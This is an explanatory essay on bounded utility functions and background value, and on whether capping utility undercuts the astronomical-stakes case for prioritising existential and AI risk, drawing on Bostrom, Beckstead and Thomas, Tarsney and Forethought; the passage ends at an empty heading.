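# Bounded utility, background value and the case for reducing AI risk

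## Bounded utility, background value and the stakes of AI risk

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so that a person can rank options even when their outcomes are uncertain. A bounded utility function never assigns a number above a fixed cap. More value always gets a higher number, but past some point the increase is small.

Eighteenth-century mathematicians used the idea of bounded utility to address a puzzle about gambling, but it also bears on how to prioritize existential risk, including the risk from artificial intelligence. According to a well-known argument, people who want to do good should put reducing this risk ahead of almost everything else, because humanity's future could contain an astronomical number of lives. A cap on utility seems to undercut this argument. If there is a limit to how much the future can count, a tiny chance of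 saving it may be worth less than a modest good that is certain. Much of the dispute is about background value, which is the value elsewhere in the universe or in the past that no present choice can affect.

### Expected value and expected utility

Suppose a rescue team can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving ten people and otherwise save nobody. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. If value is the number of people saved, the safe option has an expected value of 1 and the risky one has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. An agent who ranks options by expected value alone is risk-neutral. On this view, saving twice as many people is exactly twice as good, so the team should take the risk.

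Expected utility adds a step in which the agent converts each number of lives into utility with some function u before multiplying by the probabilities. For example, u(n) = 1 − 2^(−n) gives 0 for no lives, 0.5 for one, 0.75 for two and about 0.999 for ten, and never reaches 1. With this function, the safe option has an expected utility of 0.5 and the risky one has half of 0.999, which is slightly less, so the team should save the one person. Replacing the ten people with ten billion would not change this, because half of any number below 1 is still below 0.5.

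Few people would want a rescue team to be that cautious, but the function breaks no rule of standard decision theory. The usual foundation for that theory is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four axioms, all of them about preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
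- Transitivity: if the first is at least as good as the second, and the second at least as good as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if a lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison, in the same proportion, leaves the comparison as it was.

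Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four conditions acts as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Their preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit.

Valuing everyone's life equally does not require utility to be linear in the number of lives saved. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) describes an agent who cares only about saving lives, always prefers to save more of them, and is indifferent between saving any one person and any other. The axioms require this agent to maximise the expectation of some increasing function of the number of lives saved, but that function can curve as sharply as you like. The agent can therefore care equally about everyone and still be very cautious about the total. In the rescue example, the first life adds half a unit of utility and the tenth adds about a thousandth, but "tenth" is only a position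 in the count, so swapping one person for another changes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* draws the same lesson for total utilitarians. They rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, but logic alone does not oblige them to assign twice the utility to twice the welfare.

An old argument for making utility linear in value appeals to the law of large numbers. Over a long enough series of independent gambles, someone who maximises expected value will almost certainly come out ahead of someone who follows any other given rule. Tarsney reports a general consensus that this argument fails, partly because nobody faces an infinite series of gambles. It looks especially weak for human extinction, a gamble that can hardly be repeated. But the freedom that the axioms allow is also troubling, because they don't require anyone to prefer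 a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51% chance of saving ten. Tarsney says that some part of a complete theory of choice should require this.

### Why some people cap utility

The main argument for a cap is that, without one, a tiny probability of an enormous payoff can dominate a decision. In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. (Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem in a blog post two years before.) The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who thinks that the value of happy days adds up without limit. The mugger claims magical powers and promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the probability that this will happen at one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16), so he expects to gain 100 days in exchange for one and hands the wallet over. If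 he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised him more days. But if no quantity of happy days can be worth more than, say, a trillion times the first one, then at Pascal's odds the best possible promise is worth only a ten-thousandth of a day, and he should keep his wallet.

The St Petersburg game is much older, and Nicolaus Bernoulli raised an early version of it in 1713. In its standard form, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n dollars, where n is the number of flips. The expected winnings are ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, or 1 + 1 + 1 without end, so a risk-neutral player should pay any finite price to play. Yet three times in four the game pays $4 or less, and the philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few of us would pay even $25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the first solution to a 1728 letter in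 which the mathematician Gabriel Cramér remarked that a sum beyond 10 or 20 million coins would give him no more pleasure than 20 million. Cramér also saw that this game could be solved with the milder assumption that each extra coin matters less than the one before. But Karl Menger showed in 1934 that this assumption is too weak in general, because one can bring the paradox back by raising the prizes until they double in utility instead of in dollars. A cap on utility makes such a series of prizes impossible. If the cap is 2^20 units, about a million, the first twenty possible stopping points contribute one unit each, everything beyond them contributes one more, and the whole game is worth 21 units.

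Kenneth Arrow argued in 1970 that, for this reason, a rational agent's utility function should be bounded. The axioms alone don't require this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they do, because continuity rules out any prize of infinite utility, but the function u(n) = n is unbounded and never takes an infinite value. The axioms imply a bound only if they are extended to lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as the St Petersburg game, and someone who prefers unbounded utility can reject that extension. A bound is therefore a choice, and it has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that anyone who avoids chasing tiny chances of enormous gains must either sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain because of a slight extra risk or give up transitivity.

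### The astronomical argument

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. To work out what such a catastrophe would cost, Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), asks how many lives there could be without it. The modest answer keeps everyone at home. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and at least a billion people can live on it at any one time, there is room for 10^18 years of human life, which makes 10^16 lives of about a century each. The large answer lets civilisation spread through the reachable universe and assumes that most future minds run on computers. Bostrom puts a lower bound on that future at 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. (With biological humans only, the estimate is 10^34 years.)

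The argument works even with the modest figure of 10^16 lives. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, would then save 10^8 lives in expectation. For the large figure, Bostrom allows only a 1% chance that it is right and considers a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^−20, which gives an expected gain of 10^30 lives. (The paper's printed total comes to 10^20, apparently a slip that understates the case.) Bostrom concludes that one might rank even the tiniest reduction in existential risk above saving a billion lives for certain.

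The reasoning depends on assumptions about value and an assumption about risk. The assumptions about value are that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet. The assumption about risk is that one should rank options by expected value. A cap on utility does not change the assumptions about value. Someone can agree that 10^16 lives contain 10^16 times the value of one life and still deny that a one-in-a-billion chance of securing them is better than a certain good. Tarsney describes the intuition here as the view that pursuing the long shot is permissible but not required, and expects even committed utilitarians to find it appealing.

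Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists advanced AI with nuclear weapons and synthetic biology as a source of existential risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligent systems under human control.

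### One choice and its symbols

A donor can fund one of two projects. The first will certainly save s = 100 lives. The second will lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by p = 10^−9, or one in a billion. This number is illustrative, not an estimate of what any real project achieves. The stake, V, is the value gained if humanity avoids the catastrophe, which is mainly the value of its future. On Bostrom's figures, V might be 10^16 or 10^52 lives.

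For a risk-neutral donor, the second project is better whenever p × V is greater than s, which here means whenever the future holds more than 10^11 (a hundred billion) lives. If V is 10^16, p × V is ten million lives, which is 100,000 times s.

A donor with a curved utility function must first decide what the function applies to. The world contains value beyond the 100 lives, including the lives of people who have already died, of billions alive now whom neither project will affect, and perhaps of those on inhabited planets that no one on Earth will ever reach. The background value, B, is everything of value that the present choice cannot change. Total value is B plus whatever the choice adds. Tarsney uses this division to find out when one option stochastically dominates another, which means that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of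 reaching some level. Tarsney illustrates the division with a young woman choosing a fund for her retirement savings. She ultimately cares about her net worth, which is the value of the shares she buys now plus the value of everything else she owns.

If utility depends on total value in the same way, the first project has a utility of u(B + s). The second has an expected utility of

p × u(B + V) + (1 − p) × u(B),

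and it is the better one when

p × [u(B + V) − u(B)] > u(B + s) − u(B).

This simplification leaves out the possibility that humanity survives whichever project gets the money, in which case the 100 lives come on top of both V and B. The omission puts the second project at a disadvantage, because 100 extra lives add less utility to a world that already contains V if the utility function flattens as value rises.

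When u is a straight line, B drops out of the inequality, leaving p × V > s. When u is curved, B may stay in. Daniel Bernoulli gave the classic illustration in 1738, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* recounts. A lottery ticket offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Paying 9,000 ducats for it makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper, and the only difference between them is how much wealth they already have.

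The donor's problem has the same form, with the value of the rest of the universe replacing the rich man's fortune. Does a cap on utility change the choice between saving 100 lives for certain and reducing the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion, and does the answer depend on B?

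## The case that a cap on value weakens the argument

If we count only what the donor's choice adds, so that B is zero, a cap can reverse that choice. Take the function u(W) = W/(L + W), where W is the total number of lives and L is the number at which utility reaches half its cap of 1. Other capped functions flatten faster or more slowly, but this one is easy to work with. Let L be ten billion (10^10), slightly more than the number of people alive today.

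| Lives | Utility | Worth to a risk-neutral donor, with ten billion lives as 1 | Worth under the cap, on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^16 | 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | almost 2 |
| 10^52 | 1 − 10^−42 | 10^42 | almost 2 |

Bostrom's modest future is now worth about twice as much as the present generation, instead of a million times as much. Moving from that future to the large one, with its digital minds and distant galaxies, adds a millionth of a unit of utility, as much as the first 10,000 lives add.

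For the donor, saving 100 lives for certain has a utility of about 10^−8, while a one-in-a-billion chance of securing the whole future has an expected utility of at most 10^−9. The sure benefit is at least ten times better, although a risk-neutral donor who expected the future to contain 10^16 lives would rate the long shot 100,000 times better. No discovery about the size of the future could change this, because the long shot can never be worth more than about p × L, or ten lives. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone confident that survival is good may need to know exactly how good it is before deciding how much weight to give extinction risk.

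Extinction still matters under the cap. A project that lowered the risk by one in a million would be worth as much as saving about 10,000 lives for certain, far more than the 100. The cap defeats the argument for the tiniest reductions in risk, while larger reductions have to be weighed against other good causes.

### The devil's deals

The case for a cap goes beyond Pascal's mugging. In a story by Beckstead and Thomas, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for 10 years but works with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so it multiplies the expected years by 9.99. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has only about a 2 in 10^22 chance of working, and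 the person dies that night.

Each trade looked like an improvement, but the whole series looks like a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite payoff that would make the long shot better.
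- Timidity: for some payoff, no increase in its size, however vast, can make up for a slight drop in its probability. This holds however strictly one defines "slight".
- Non-transitivity: the theory's rankings sometimes break the transitivity axiom.

The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, one can start from any sure payoff and build a chain of prospects, each better than the one before but slightly less likely to yield anything. A finite number of steps can bring the probability down to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the final prospect is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

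Few philosophers want to give up transitivity, though Temkin uses chains like this to question it in *Rethinking the Good*. Anyone who keeps it must accept either timidity or recklessness. Under expected value theory, which one they accept depends on whether value has a cap. If it has none, then for any sure payoff x and any probability p, some payoff y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so a chance p of y has a higher expected value than x for certain. If p is one in a billion, y only has to be more than a billion times as good. If no payoff is worth more than n times x, a chance smaller than 1/n can never beat x, as with Pascal's mugger. The same reasoning applies to utility, so a donor who maximises expected utility can avoid recklessness only with a bounded utility function.

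Some rival theories of risk also need a cap. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory replaces the probability p with a weight r(p), which lets a cautious person count bad outcomes more heavily. But a long shot at a payoff y is then worth r(p) × u(y), which still grows without limit if u does. Ignoring very small probabilities avoids recklessness without a cap, but the rule has to be modified, because when payoffs vary continuously, every exact payoff has probability zero and would be ignored. Beckstead and Thomas modify it by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Under their version, a chance of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance of creating one life if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second is just above it.

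Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. For any sure thing, a reckless person prefers a tiny chance of some finite payoff, and must like the same chance of an infinite payoff at least as much. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. Reckless descendants would probably still put nearly all their resources into looking for it instead of building a finite utopia.

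### Contradictions without a cap

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without assuming that a utility function exists, or even that preferences are transitive. Imagine an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before, meaning that a coin flip between nothing and the next prize is better than getting the current prize for certain. Consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of the first prize, a 1/8 chance of the second, and so on. Now replace each result, including nothing, with a coin flip between nothing and the next prize up. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than the old one. But the chances of nothing and of each prize are unchanged, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

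If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, Christiano gets a worse result. Suppose a lottery pays +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The terms of its expected utility are +0.5, −0.75, +1.125, −1.6875 and so on. If we pair the terms from the start, every pair is negative, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. If we instead set the first term aside and pair the rest, the first term and every pair are positive, so the lottery seems better than nothing.

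*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum essay defending bounded utility, relies on a related argument by the philosopher Vann McGee, in which a bookmaker exploits someone whose utility has no cap. In a simple version, someone flips a coin until it lands tails. On the first bet, the bettor loses 1 unit of utility if tails comes on the first flip and gains 3 if it comes on the second. On the second bet, the bettor loses 4 if tails comes on the second flip and gains 12 if it comes on the third. On the third, the bettor loses 13 if tails comes on the third flip and gains 39 if it comes on the fourth. Every bet has a positive expected utility (for the first, −1/2 + 3/4 = 1/4). But whenever the game ends, the bettor loses 1 unit more on one bet than they gain from the bet before, so someone who accepts the whole series is certain to lose 1 unit. The bookmaker has to more than triple the stakes each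 time, and a cap on utility would make that impossible.

Both arguments use lotteries or sets of bets that never end, which a defender of unbounded utility can refuse to consider. Christiano replies that anyone who thinks unlimited utility is possible should give some probability to facing such a lottery. McGee grants that mortals never place infinitely many bets, but thinks it would be surprising if rationality depended on that. The devil's deals are harder to dismiss because they stop after 50,000 trades.

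None of these arguments shows that the cap is low enough to matter. If L were 10^60 lives instead of 10^10, utility would still rise almost in proportion to lives up to Bostrom's 10^52, and the astronomical argument would barely weaken. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objected that a cap at any practical figure looks like insensitivity to scale, while a much higher one makes no practical difference. The author replied that the bound is far above the good futures one might hope for, but not wildly higher.

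### Why the cap might be low

The case for a low cap therefore depends on judgements about what is valuable. In *Aggregation within lives*, Temkin (2009) argues that adding up the good moments is often a deeply implausible way to judge even a single life. Simple addition implies that a long enough life of nothing but faintly pleasant moments would be better than a century of the richest human experience. Temkin has also sketched a model in which each ideal, such as equality or total welfare, can add only a limited amount to how good an outcome is, much as gymnastics judges once scored routines out of a fixed maximum.

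Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considers a similar idea in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, a dialogue between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself. The non-utilitarian suggests that "extra lives matter up to some point, and then matter less". The utilitarian replies that once something counts as a benefit, enough of it can outweigh everything else. Karnofsky sympathises with both. If these were the only arguments for reducing existential risk, he would spend a chunk of a $1 billion budget on it, but probably not most. He supports work on AI risk mainly because he thinks the danger is very large and very neglected, so it would deserve attention even on much lower estimates of how many people it might affect. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* takes the compatible view that one can give overriding importance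 to the far future without being risk-neutral.

The most vivid case for a low cap comes from Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, in which Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended and nature has recovered. Everyone stays in our solar system, although humanity could reach about 10^22 stars. If value is linear in resources, this civilisation achieves roughly one part in 10^22 of what is possible.

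Anyone who accepts that fraction must also accept certain gambles, because Forethought defines amounts of value by gambles. One future is twice as good as another if an even chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is as good as the second for certain. On the linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is therefore better than a guarantee of the common-sense utopia. Anyone who rejects this gamble, and would still reject it at even odds, is treating the utopia as more than halfway to the best that humanity could achieve. A utility function that fits that judgement must flatten at the scale of one star system.

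Forethought takes this argument seriously but does not endorse a low cap. If the cap applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is very large, the function may be nearly linear across everything humanity could do. If the cap applies only to the difference humanity makes, the view can violate stochastic dominance, and it must also account for suffering. Suppose we cap good and bad things separately, at the same level, and a utopia in one star system is already halfway to the cap on goods. A civilisation that filled all 10^22 stars and used one part in 10^22 of its resources for something terrible would then be at least halfway to the cap on bads, and would lose half its value.

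Capping only the goods makes this worse, because a small chance of a vast and terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, and extinction might look preferable. Netting goods against bads before applying the cap has another odd result. A million galaxies of misery, exactly offset by galaxies of happiness, would count as no better than extinction, but adding one happy star system would make the whole future count as mostly great.

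### The price of timidity

The function from the start of this section is timid. Someone who is certain of 10^13 lives has a utility of just over 0.999. A 99.9% chance of a prize has an expected utility below 0.999, however large the prize is. So that person should refuse to trade the 10^13 lives for a 99.9% chance of 10^52.

Beckstead and Thomas try to show that this is unreasonable by dividing such a trade into small steps. The starting point is a 10% chance of saving some number of lives. Each step multiplies the number saved by ten in 99% of the cases where the rescue works, and reduces it by a thousandth of the original number in the other 1%. Each step looks like a clear improvement. After 1,000 steps, nobody is saved in that 1% of cases, which leaves a 9.9% chance of saving an enormous number of lives. By transitivity, this should be better than the original 10% chance, but timidity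 sometimes implies that it isn't.

If the original figure is 10^13 lives, someone with the function above accepts the first five steps and refuses the sixth. That step offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^19 lives instead of 10^18, but carries a 0.1% chance of saving ten billion fewer. It greatly increases the expected number of lives saved. But the defender can reply that 10^18 lives are already within a hundred-millionth of the maximum value, so saving more adds almost nothing, while the unlucky case is about a thousandth below the maximum and has more to lose. Beckstead and Thomas call a limit on value perhaps the most natural explanation of timidity. It is sensible to refuse the devil's next ticket if it is barely better than the one you have, however many years it promises.

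This reply is harder to accept at ordinary odds. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the outcome depends on a fair coin toss. One option gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the cap, the first option is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years. Raising the cap would avoid this verdict, but it would also restore some of the force of the astronomical argument. Beckstead and Thomas also object that a cap can make our choices depend on how much value exists in remote galaxies.

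Uncertainty about ethics can also remove the protection a cap provides. Suppose someone is 99% confident that value has a cap and handles the remaining doubt by maximising expected utility across moral theories. Suppose they also prefer one option to another whenever every theory they take seriously ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that their overall utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions. A sum that includes an unbounded function is unbounded, so even slight credence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless. To keep the cap's protection, they need another rule for moral uncertainty, such as following whichever theory they find most credible.

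## The case that a large background makes bounded utility nearly linear

In a world with no background value, the cap reversed the donor's choice. If the utility function applies to everything of value, the donor starts from B instead of zero, and the choice depends on how much the function bends between B and B + V. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough interval, which is why Forethought expects a cap on the value of a vast universe to make little practical difference.

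### How far the straight line holds

A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point from its slope and curvature there. For a gain of x on top of B,

u(B + x) − u(B) ≈ u′(B) × x + ½ × u″(B) × x².

Here u′ is the slope of the utility function, and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes, which is negative wherever the function is flattening. The first term on the right is the straight-line estimate, which treats every unit of the gain as worth the same as the first. Absolute risk aversion, A, is −u″/u′ and measures how sharply the function bends. Substituting it gives

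u(B + x) − u(B) ≈ u′(B) × x × [1 − ½ × A(B) × x].

The straight-line estimate is therefore too high by a fraction of about A(B) × x / 2, or about 1% when A(B) × x is 0.02. Utility is nearly linear for gains well below 1/A(B). For larger gains the expansion becomes unreliable, and one has to use the utility function itself.

For u(W) = W/(L + W), where L is the number of lives at which utility reaches half its cap, A(B) equals 2/(L + B). The near-linear range therefore widens as the background grows. With this function it is also easy to work out the gain exactly. Securing V adds L × V/[(L + B)(L + B + V)] to utility, while the straight-line estimate is L × V/(L + B)². The true gain is the estimate multiplied by

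(L + B)/(L + B + V).

The table applies this correction to the donor's one-in-a-billion chance of securing 10^16 lives, which a risk-neutral donor would value as highly as saving ten million lives for certain. (Saving 100 lives is such a small gain that it needs no correction.)

| L + B | L + B in lives | Correction factor | Worth of the long shot, in lives saved for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100V | 10^18 | 0.99 | 9,900,000 |
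| V | 10^16 | 0.5 | 5,000,000 |
| V/1,000,000 | 10^10 | 0.000001 | 10 |

The last row is the case without a background, where L is ten billion and saving the 100 lives is easily the better option. In the first row, the cap reduces the long shot's value by only 1%. L and B appear only as a sum, so a large background has the same effect on this comparison as a much larger L. With a large background, utility is very close to its cap and every gain is tiny in absolute terms, but the value of the 100 lives shrinks in almost the same proportion as the value of the future.

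The donor doesn't need the function to be nearly linear to prefer the long shot. When V is far larger than L + B, the long shot is worth about p × (L + B) lives. That is more than the 100 lives the donor could save for certain once L + B passes 10^11, which is only a hundred-thousandth of V. If p is smaller, L + B must be larger. At p = 10^−13, a risk-neutral donor would value the long shot at 1,000 lives, but under the cap it would beat the certain 100 only if L + B were more than a ninth of V.

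### Why a small probability does not help

A donor's choice falls within the near-linear range only if V, the value of humanity's entire future, is small compared with the background value B. It isn't enough that one donor can do very little about the risk of catastrophe, because that makes only the probability p small. The long shot adds p × [u(B + V) − u(B)] to expected utility. This gain is exactly proportional to p for every utility function, but the difference inside the brackets spans the whole of V however small p is.

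Suppose that L and B are both ten billion lives. Saving ten million people for certain is then a small change, and the straight-line estimate overstates its worth by only about 0.05%. A one-in-a-billion chance of securing 10^16 lives also saves ten million people in expectation, but it is worth only about as much as saving 20 lives for certain. This is because success would multiply the value of the world by a million, and the utility function is nearly flat long before that point.

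Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on there being far more value elsewhere than humanity could ever create, which it thinks is especially likely if alien civilisations exist. It also depends on A falling as the background grows. For some capped functions, including Forethought's example of the hyperbolic tangent, A approaches a constant, so a larger background doesn't bring the function closer to linear.

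Within the near-linear range, someone with a capped view would care only slightly more about losses than about gains, although Forethought says they would still care much more about losses. With the function above and L + B equal to 100V, the drop in utility from losing V is about 2% larger than the rise from gaining V. A large asymmetry would indicate that the stakes were outside the near-linear range.

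### Average welfare and diminishing value

A similar argument works for some views that put no cap on total value. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in them, so it seems to care little about how many people the future contains. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, credit the researcher Carl Shulman with sketching the reply in a 2014 blog post. Suppose that m lives lie beyond our reach, in the past or in distant places, and that we can add n new lives whose welfare is higher than the average of those m by an amount w. The overall average then rises by

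w × n/(n + m).

This is the same curve as W/(L + W), with m in place of L. If m is 1,000, adding 10 lives raises the average by 0.0099w and adding 20 lives raises it by 0.0196w, almost twice as much. Adding 1,000 lives raises it by 0.5w, but adding 2,000 raises it by only 0.67w, and no number of new lives can raise it by more than w. As long as the new population is small compared with the inaccessible one, an average utilitarian should value twice as many good lives about twice as much.

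Shulman makes the same point about views on which each extra life matters less than the one before, though these views vary too much for a single formula. The rescue team's function halves the value of each successive life, so it gives future generations almost no weight. But people who hold such views usually accept that the value of adding one, a thousand or a million people to a population of seven billion is roughly proportional to the number added. They expect sharply diminishing returns only when a change is large relative to the total. If the total includes a past population much larger than the present generation, ten more generations should be worth about ten times as much as one.

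For gains larger than the inaccessible population, the value depends on the particular curve. Shulman tries a logarithmic curve, which flattens but has no cap. Our supercluster of galaxies gives off about 10^25 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. On a logarithmic curve, multiplying the population by that number would add over 500 times as much utility as increasing it by 10%. A logarithmic view could therefore still favour a very large future, though by a far smaller factor than a linear view would.

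The size of the stake can also depend on what counts as one's own influence. Someone who thinks "our planet is a mote in a vast universe" might neglect its future, and so might everyone elsewhere who reasons the same way. In Shulman's example, their combined neglect reduces the universe's value by 10%. Under some decision theories, each of them should choose as if deciding for all of them. The stake would then be much larger and the background smaller, so the curve of the utility function might matter after all.

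### The convergence theorems

Tarsney and Thomas turn the argument about averages into theorems. On an additive view, the value of a world is the sum of separate contributions, one from each life. Total utilitarianism is additive, but average utilitarianism is not, because on the average view a new life's contribution depends on how well off everyone else is.

One example starts with ten billion people, each with a welfare of 1. The options are to raise everyone's welfare to 2 or to create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Under total utilitarianism, creating new people is better if there are enough of them. Under average utilitarianism it is always worse, because raising everyone's welfare brings the average to 2, while creating new people always leaves it below 1.5.

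A background population can change this verdict. Suppose there are 100 billion new people, and a background population Z, with an average welfare of 0, exists whatever we do. A formula in Tarsney and Thomas's first theorem gives the size of Z at which the ranking flips. If Z contains more than about 4.3 billion lives, average utilitarianism also ranks creating the new people as better.

This is an instance of ordinal convergence. One view converges ordinally with another if, whenever the second ranks population X above population Y, the first ranks X plus Z above Y plus Z once Z is large enough. How large Z must be can depend on X and Y. Ordinal convergence concerns only which option is better, but choices involving probabilities also depend on how much better it is. Cardinal convergence therefore also requires the relative sizes of differences in value to agree, to within any chosen margin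 of error.

In the example, an additive view that sums welfare counts creating the new people as 15 times as great an improvement as raising everyone's welfare to 2. Average utilitarianism counts the two improvements as equal at the background size where its ranking flips. With a background of ten trillion lives, it counts creating the new people as 14.8 times as great an improvement. Average utilitarianism can therefore agree with the additive view about which improvement is greater at a much smaller background than it needs to agree about how much greater.

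According to the theorem, average utilitarianism converges in both senses with a critical-level view. On such a view, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some level c, and its contribution is the amount of the excess. Here c is the average welfare of the background. Adding a group changes the overall average by the group's total welfare above c, divided by the number of people in the group and the background together. With a large enough background, the divisor is practically the same whichever group one adds, so only the total above c affects the comparison between groups.

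A second theorem covers "variable value" views, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983. In the simplest form, a population's value is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its size that rises towards a ceiling. For small populations, this can behave like total utilitarianism. For large ones, the function is close to its ceiling, so only the average still matters. With a large enough background, these views converge with the same critical-level view as average utilitarianism does. But Tarsney and Thomas can't say in general how large the background must be, because the size function can stay close to a straight line up to any population size before it levels off.

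As the background grows, several non-additive egalitarian theories converge with additive views that give extra weight to the worse off. But one non-additive theory becomes more extreme. It ranks people from worst off to best off and shrinks the weight on each person's welfare by a fixed proportion at every step, and it converges with a view that gives the worse off infinite priority.

### Extinction under average utilitarianism

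Tarsney and Thomas apply their first theorem to the trade-off between present welfare and the risk of extinction. They assume that ten billion people are alive now, with an average welfare of 1, and that another 10^17 people will live, with an average welfare of 2, if humanity avoids catastrophe. That is roughly how many people would live if the population stayed at ten billion for another billion years and each person lived for a century. The initial probability of catastrophe is 50%, and the background population has an average welfare of 0.

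They then ask how much of its own welfare the present generation should give up, per unit of probability, to lower the risk. They assume that an average utilitarian ranks uncertain options by the expected value of the average. The last column of the table converts their exchange rates into the largest sacrifice worth making to lower the risk by one in 100 million.

| Background lives | Exchange rate | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
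|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.000002% |
| 10^13 | 4,001 | 0.004% |
| 10^20 | 19,990,000 | 20% |
| Critical-level view, any background | 20,000,000 | 20% |

In the second row, the background is 1,000 times the size of the present generation but only a ten-thousandth of the size of the potential future. It doubles the value of survival, because catastrophe would now leave the average close to 0 instead of at 1, while survival would still bring it to almost 2. It changes the effect of the present generation's sacrifice even more. Without a background, if catastrophe strikes, the people alive now are everyone who ever lives, so lowering their welfare by one unit lowers the average by one unit. With 10^13 other lives in the average, the same sacrifice lowers it by only about a thousandth of a unit.

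In this middle case, the importance of avoiding extinction therefore grows with the background but hardly at all with the size of the future. The capped function behaves the same way when V is much larger than L + B, because the long shot is then worth about p × (L + B) however large V is. The average view comes close to the critical-level view only in the third row, where the background outnumbers the future by 1,000 to one. There, it gives twice as much weight to a future with twice as many people. Tarsney and Thomas consider both background figures realistic but are more confident of the smaller one.

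### Critical levels and capped totals

The critical level can reverse the conclusion. If the background consisted of flourishing alien civilisations with an average welfare of 3, each future person in the example would fall one unit short of that average. An average utilitarian would then count their existence as a loss, and a larger future as a larger loss, even though all of them have good lives. Under a capped function of total welfare, adding a life with positive welfare always increases utility because it raises the total, however well off everyone else is.

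None of Tarsney and Thomas's theorems covers a capped function of total welfare, the kind of view Forethought discusses, but a lemma in their appendix gives a general test. One takes the difference in value that a group makes when it joins the background and rescales it by a factor that depends only on the background's size. If, as the background grows, the result approaches a quantity that adds up across groups, the view converges both ordinally and cardinally with the additive view that ranks groups by that quantity.

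The function W/(L + W) passes this test if the background has a fixed, positive average welfare. A group with total welfare x adds L × x/[(L + B)(L + B + x)] to utility. Multiplying this by (L + B)²/L gives x × (L + B)/(L + B + x), which approaches x as B grows. The limit is therefore total utilitarianism, with a critical level of zero.

The condition about average welfare matters because the capped view needs a large amount of background value, which a large number of background lives may not provide. For an average utilitarian, a background of 10^20 lives with an average welfare of 0 is enough to make the future's size count almost linearly, as the table shows. For someone with a capped total, the same lives sum to zero, so they don't change B or make the curve any straighter. Tarsney and Thomas think an average close to zero, or slightly below it, is plausible if most of the background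 consists of small animals with short lives.

### When the background is uncertain

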